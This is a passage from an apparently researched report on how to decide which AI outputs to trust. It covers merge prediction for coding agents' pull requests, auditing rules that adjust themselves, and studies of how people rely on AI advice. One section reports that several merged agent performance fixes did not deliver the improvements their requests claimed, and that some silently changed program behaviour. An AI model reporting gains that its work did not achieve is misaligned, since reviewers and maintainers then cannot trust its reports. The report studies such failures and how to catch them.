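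One attribute drives this result: whether the same person submitted and merged the request. When that was true, the odds of a merge were 5,419 times as high. But this attribute is known only once a request has been merged. Submitters merged 77.5% of the merged agent requests themselves, so if no unmerged request had this attribute, it alone would give an AUROC of about 0.89.

The pattern probably has a real basis, because developers who run an agent on their own project can approve its work themselves. Whether the submitter has permission to merge is known in advance, so a predictor could legitimately use it, but the study doesn't show how well that would work.

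Review activity causes a similar problem. Nachuma and Zibran found that having received at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging. They suggest that reviewers spend their time on changes that already look viable. If so, a review is partly a sign that a decision is already under way. The agent's step record would be a safer source because it exists before the pull request does.

This kind of leakage predates coding agents. Pansuriya and colleagues cite work by Dey and Mockus in which AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.77 without the features that change after a request is opened.

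The clearest comparison for agents comes from Yu, Liu and Zhang's *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (November 2026). They tried to predict which of 71,677 requests by six agents would be merged. One predictor used each request's completed history, including the number of reviews. The other used only the agent's name, the type of task (taken from the title) and how many agent requests the project had already received. The table gives the AUROC for each predictor.

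| Test requests | Completed history | Facts known at opening |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.832 | 0.741 |
| Projects not in the training data | 0.807 | 0.710 |
| Requests after 15 August 2025 | 0.801 | 0.641 |

In a random sample of pull requests, three facts available without reading the code predict fairly well whether maintainers will merge a request. Much of that predictive power comes from the agent's name. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and between 51% and 65% of those from each of the other agents. Based on the published counts, the name alone gives an AUROC of about 0.68.

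Agents also differ so much that a pooled pattern can mislead. Some requests include a line crediting a co-author. Overall, maintainers merged 55.6% of requests with that line and 77.5% of those without it. But half of the requests came from Codex, which rarely adds the line, and when Codex is excluded, the merge rate was 23.7 percentage points higher for requests with the line.

### Accepted code that doesn't work

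Perfectly predicting which changes maintainers accept would still not reliably identify errors, because maintainers merge some faulty changes and reject some sound ones. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Merged, Not Measured* by running agents' fixes for slow software. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement they claimed, three delivered less, and nine gave no significant improvement or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs the tests didn't cover.

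Rejected fixes did worse, with the claimed improvement holding up in only six of the 23 that Qi and colleagues managed to run. Acceptance may therefore be some evidence of quality, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the rejected fixes came from requests that reported a measurement, the merged ones came from requests that changed a test, and the researchers tested the two groups differently.

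History was the main predictor of acceptance. The acceptance rate rose with the agent's record in the project, from between 31% and 37% to 70%, and with the project's earlier merge rate for other agent requests, from 33% to 84%. Both are known in advance, so neither leaks the outcome. But they are a poor basis for skipping review, because a company that trusted code with a high predicted chance of acceptance would check least in projects whose maintainers approve almost everything.

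Rejection of an agent's request is as ambiguous as a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding by Peralta and colleagues that only 35.7% of rejected agent requests reflected clear failures by the agent. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agent requests, so many merges may not record anyone's judgement of the code.

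A better label is whether someone later had to repair the change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent requests for 30 days and found a verified fix for 4.5% of them. In the same projects and period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. The 4.5% is a minimum for the share of faulty changes, because some faults take more than 30 days to appear and others are never fixed.

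Metadata from the time of the merge hardly predicted these fixes. Changes that needed one had received slightly less review, and the study's effect sizes convert to AUROCs of about 0.61 for time under review and 0.62 for the number of review comments and similar items. The number of commits (saved steps in the work) was close to chance in the pooled data, at 0.51. Within a single project, however, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Projects probably differ in how finely people and agents split their work, which would hide the pattern in the pooled data.

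Reading the code may not help much more. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a model that uses the code changes to predict later modification with an AUROC of 0.671, although modification is a broader outcome than repair.

The choice of label can change how agents compare with people. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, looked for merged changes that introduced bugs in Python projects. Agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, but agents looked worse when measured by the number of follow-up fixes.

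### How rules go out of date

A rule for accepting outputs, like a metadata field's error rate, can become outdated when the model or the mix of tasks changes. If an update doubles the error rate in the low-risk group from 10% to 20%, accepting an answer from that group costs $10 on average, twice the price of a check. The rule will still accept those answers because their metadata hasn't changed.

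The fall from 0.741 to 0.641 in Yu and colleagues' test on later requests shows how quickly this can happen. They also trained their fuller predictor without Codex requests and tested it on requests from all six agents, where its AUROC was 0.613, compared with 0.832 when the training data included Codex. On Codex's requests alone it scored 0.422, worse than guessing. A company that adopts a new coding agent could face a similar problem.

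Changes in users and tasks can affect an agent's merge rate even if the model stays the same. New maintainers may be stricter, and staff who start by giving the agent simple fixes may later ask it to redesign whole features. A rate from one setting is also a poor guide to another. GitHub Copilot's merge rate was 43% in Nachuma and Zibran's sample, 51% in Yu and colleagues' and 69% in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues'. The last sample covers only Python projects and leaves out open requests, which explains part of the gap.

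Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and found that merge rates stayed fairly stable. But the features that predict which pull requests are merged could still change, even if the average merge rate doesn't.

Testing before release can't fully establish which outputs to trust. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for deciding when testers have seen enough kinds of failure to stop. Its guarantee applies to the mix of tasks expected after release, but users may bring a different mix a year later.

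Auditing a random sample of accepted outputs can reveal a rising error rate among them, which checking only the outputs that the rule flags would miss. User complaints can miss it too, because users are least likely to notice convincing errors.

A company needs more than a handful of audits to reliably detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose it audits 30 low-risk answers each period and investigates if it finds at least seven errors. It will detect a rise from 10% to 20% only about 39% of the time. With 200 audits and a threshold of 29 errors, it will detect the rise about 98% of the time. Under both schemes, roughly 3% of periods in which nothing has changed will trigger a false alarm. The audits can cover their own cost, since at a 10% error rate a $5 check prevents $5 of losses on average.

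Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn such audits into a rule that adjusts itself. The company first decides what share of all errors may escape checking, say 10%. The rule then works as follows:

1. Check every output whose confidence score is below a threshold.
2. Check each remaining output with a small fixed probability, say 5%.
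3. If one of these random checks finds an error, raise the threshold so that more outputs get checked.
4. If a check below the threshold finds an error, lower the threshold slightly.

An error found by a 5% random check represents about 20 errors among the accepted outputs, so it has to move the threshold much further. With these settings, the upward step is 170 times as large as the downward step.

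The score can be any signal of how trustworthy an output is, so a risk score built from metadata would qualify. The guarantee also holds if the model or the tasks change. On average, the share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / *n*

where *η* sets the size of the steps, *γ* is the probability of a random check and *n* is the expected number of errors so far, caught or not. With *η* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.05, the limit is 3 percentage points after 1,000 errors but 30 points after 100, so the guarantee says little when errors are rare. It also assumes that the auditor is always right.

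The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but the company has to check more answers. In the example of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, a 10% target allows 20 errors through. With a useless score, the company would have to check about 900 answers. If it knew which group each answer belonged to, it could accept 200 low-risk answers and check the other 800.

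## How people use context cues

Most people who use an AI system decide for themselves which outputs to check, with no company rule to follow. They may know some of the context, such as the question's field or whether the model looked anything up. Whether this information improves their decisions depends on how they interpret it.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is an action, such as accepting its answer. People don't always rely most on the source they trust most. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They described AI as terrible at maths, but also as the only option when they were stuck at 2 a.m.

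Appropriate reliance means accepting correct AI outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Attempts to improve it helped in seven of the studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

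*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses two common measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023. Participants answer each question alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again.

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice / wrong answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept after wrong advice / right answers followed by wrong advice

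Suppose someone gets 60 of 100 questions right alone. The AI is right on 50 of those 60 and on 30 of the other 40. The person accepts the AI's correction in 24 of those 30 cases (80%) and resists its wrong advice in four of the ten cases where it contradicts a right answer (40%), for a final score of 50 + 24 + 4 = 78. Someone who copied the AI every time would accept 100% of its corrections and resist 0% of its wrong advice but get 80 questions right, so discriminating better between right and wrong advice doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

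Even someone who uses a context cue perfectly will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, a person who accepted every answer in the low-risk group and rejected every answer in the high-risk group would accept 60 of the 200 wrong answers and reject 260 of the 800 right ones.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic, but a language model that can solve the same problems may still get the arithmetic wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. The paper calls this the "human generalization function".

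A better model can be less reliable in use if people infer from its successes that it can also do related tasks. For example, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user might give A only arithmetic but trust B with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, A would get all 100 of its questions right, while B would get 100 of its 300 wrong.

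Vafa and colleagues measured the function with an online survey that used questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each respondent estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Respondents never saw the answer they were judging.

For most random pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore collected 18,972 examples, concentrating on pairs that seemed likely to change it. A small language model trained on these examples predicted whether a respondent's estimate would change, with an AUROC of 0.81. A predictor that used only whether the earlier answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. So people use more than a subject label when they generalise. The trained model also predicted that a wrong answer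 would change people's estimates more often than a right one (46% against 32%).

Vafa and colleagues then used its predictions of people's beliefs to score eight language models. If *b* is the predicted belief that a model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, each question scores

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

and the total is divided by the highest possible score. A larger *α* gives more weight to the model's errors, and represents a user who needs more confidence before using the model. For a user who needs only 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For one who needs 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

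Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can induce false confidence. The effect is small, though. At the 99% threshold, the scores depend almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong. They imply that people would give GPT-4, on average, a little over a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The bigger problem is that people would expect each of the eight models to succeed on most of the questions it gets wrong.

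The survey asked only about language models, so it doesn't show that people judge them exactly as they judge other people. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) supports part of that account. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. A user who thinks this way would misjudge a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which did much better on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions than on its knowledge questions.

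### Errors on easy and hard tasks

If people expect a model to struggle with the same tasks they do, an error on an easy task should surprise them more than one on a hard task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks also make people use the tool less.

In one study, 577 US adults saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, a participant's best strategy is to bid exactly what they think the chance is worth.

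Participants bid an average of $0.27 after seeing one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who cared only about the expected reward, and assumed the tool would keep succeeding at the observed rate, would bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The actual bids were lower and changed much less with the error rate. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may also have doubted their own ability to get a good diagram.

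Average bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams ($0.23) and failures on hard ones ($0.25), and the margin of error excludes a difference of $0.05, the size that Anthis and colleagues had treated as meaningful. Easy-task errors did significantly affect how useful participants expected AI to be, so the errors affected an attitude without clearly affecting behaviour.

The main test averages each person's bids over simple and complex diagrams, so its result doesn't show that people ignore where a tool fails. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams could bid less on those and more on complex ones, and still have the same average as someone who learned nothing.

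### Teaching people where a model fails

If people's own generalisations are unreliable, someone could tell them where a model tends to fail. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this in three steps:

1. Find groups of similar tasks where people should rely on the AI more, or less, than they do.
2. Have a language model describe each group in plain words.
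3. Teach people the descriptions through practice examples with feedback.

The lessons were tested on two tasks: spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image model, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Person with AI, after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
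| Traffic lights | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| MMLU questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on the photographs but not on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was much better than the participants at the questions, and because its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which may already have helped people notice some of its errors.

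Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons hadn't helped with MMLU. They first asked whether there was anything useful to teach. To find out, they grouped questions by labels that already existed, such as the MMLU subject or the school maths standard that a problem tests. Let *G* be the questions in a group, *W* all the questions the model got wrong and *C* all those it got right. They describe each group with two numbers:

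coverage = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*W*|

error ratio = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*G* ∩ *C*|

Coverage here is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group, not the share of outputs that someone accepts without checking. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, the high-risk group contains 140 of the 200 errors and 260 right answers, so its coverage is 70% and its error ratio is 0.54.

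Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least a third of the answers were wrong. Among the maths standards, GPT-4o had one such group, containing 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 had five, containing 37.6%. Among the health subjects in MMLU, GPT-3.5 had two, containing 36.7% of its health errors.

All five MMLU maths subjects also met the threshold, so they contained all the maths errors. The labels therefore support a warning about maths in general, but the threshold doesn't mark any part of maths as safe. GPT-4o's single group is easy to remember, but someone who learned to avoid it would still face almost nine tenths of the model's errors.

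The next possible weakness was the automatic search for patterns. Stringham and colleagues had already found groups from the labels, and they tested whether four methods could rediscover those groups. A language model rated the best match for each group from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. The table compares two of the methods, direct prompting and Mozannar and colleagues' IntegrAI. Direct prompting means showing a language model the questions that the tested model got wrong and asking what they have in common.

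| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Direct prompting | IntegrAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 5 | 3.67 | 3.13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school maths | 7 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school maths | 4 | 3.92 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school maths | 7 | 3.66 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | 5 | 4.47 | 2.40 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.67 |

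Descriptions rated 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, while those rated 3 often left out something important. IntegrAI never scored far above 3, and direct prompting averaged at least 4 in only one of the seven rows. Adding false patterns doesn't lower a method's rating. A company that already labels its questions can avoid the problem by calculating the error ratio for each label.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues changed how they measured success. They recruited 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and asked whether they would use the AI for each of 20 MMLU questions. Participants then learned the patterns that Mozannar and colleagues' method had produced, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time, and the average improvement was statistically significant. Participants without a graduate-level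 computer science background improved by 20 percentage points on average, and the rest improved by 11.

Both results can be true, because people can recognise that a model will probably fail without knowing the answer themselves. Participants working alone in Mozannar and colleagues' study got about 47% of the MMLU questions wrong. A person with that error rate gains from ignoring the AI only where it is wrong more than 47% of the time, which is an error ratio of about 0.89. In a group with an error ratio of 0.5, the AI gets 67% right. Someone who correctly learned to distrust it there, and answered alone, would get only about 53% right. On the photographs, people and the AI were about equally good overall, so knowing where each was stronger could raise the joint score.

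However, the new user study is weaker evidence than its significance test suggests. It had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from seeing the questions twice. The scoring may also have favoured the lessons. Participants got credit for recognising that some questions matched none of the taught patterns, but before the lessons they had no patterns to compare the questions with. Their accuracy on those questions rose from 0% to 63%. If there were five such questions out of 20, as the description of the study suggests, they would account for about 16 percentage points, which is most or all of the average improvement.

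Participants also applied some lessons too widely. Accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, possibly because participants had learned that the model does well on sociology and treated the two subjects as similar. Subject labels assigned by a program would avoid this mistake but could introduce others.

### Clinicians and withheld predictions

A system can hide the AI predictions that are probably wrong instead of teaching people when to ignore them. Researchers who simulate this usually assume that when a prediction is hidden, people decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians.

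The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. Each clinician first made these decisions for three patients without AI, then for six more with an AI's estimates. For about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, the system replaced doubtful estimates with a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

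The table covers only the decisions where the system had a doubtful estimate to show or hide.

| | No AI | Doubtful estimates shown | Doubtful estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the estimates undid the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they had without AI, and about as many as clinicians who saw the wrong estimates. A hospital that planned around the 31% would underestimate the missed treatments by about a quarter.

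Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even after confirming that the patient did. The estimates still visible may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in their practice and only 2 points among those who had. But the group that had used them was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

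Real systems would probably do worse than this one. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the system withheld every wrong estimate and only a few right ones. A system that relied on context metadata would leave some wrong estimates visible and hide many more right ones from clinicians.

### Showing the circumstances to users

Few experiments seem to have shown users how old a model's knowledge is, or whether it searched the web, and then measured which answers they accepted. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) comes fairly close, but its cues concerned who wrote an answer and what supported it. Its 4,927 participants all saw AI-written answers. One group learned that AI had written them, another was told that it hadn't, and some of the other groups saw references. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), users lost trust in a chatbot whose knowledge was out of date,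 but they noticed this from its answers rather than from a displayed date.

Mozannar and colleagues tested a more general cue, a label shown as people made each decision. Whenever a task fell into one of their groups, some participants saw a description of the group and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. Among participants who had the AI but not the lessons, accuracy on the photographs was 81.4% with the recommendations and 77.2% without them. On MMLU, it was 69.8% with them and 75.0% without. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

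Telling people where an AI tends to fail has also had mixed results. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants who read this information became more accurate at judging reviews and identifying birds, but not at classifying satellite images.

Explaining how a system works can backfire. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it worked. The second group found it easier to use but wrote letters with more grammatical errors, perhaps because understanding the assistant made them trust it too much. The result is tentative because a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite. The video also didn't identify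 risky suggestions, as a cue about a particular output would.

More information about an answer can make people rely on it more without making that reliance more appropriate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied on an AI's answers more when they saw an explanation from a language model than when they saw only the source document. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more during fact-checking used its explanations more often and the underlying evidence less often, though both correlations were modest (0.26 and −0.29).

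In everyday conversations, users often have little to check an answer against. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of the AI's answers, 31.9% mentioned research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. Users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. That figure probably understates how often they checked, because the records don't show whether they opened a link or looked elsewhere.

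An experiment that shows people the age of a model's knowledge, or whether it used search, would need to report separately how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose 69 of 100 names a model gives from memory are right, as in the example of the supplier's chair. Someone who sees the note "answered without a search" might reject all 100. That would eliminate overreliance, but it would also mean rejecting 69 right answers to avoid 31 wrong ones.
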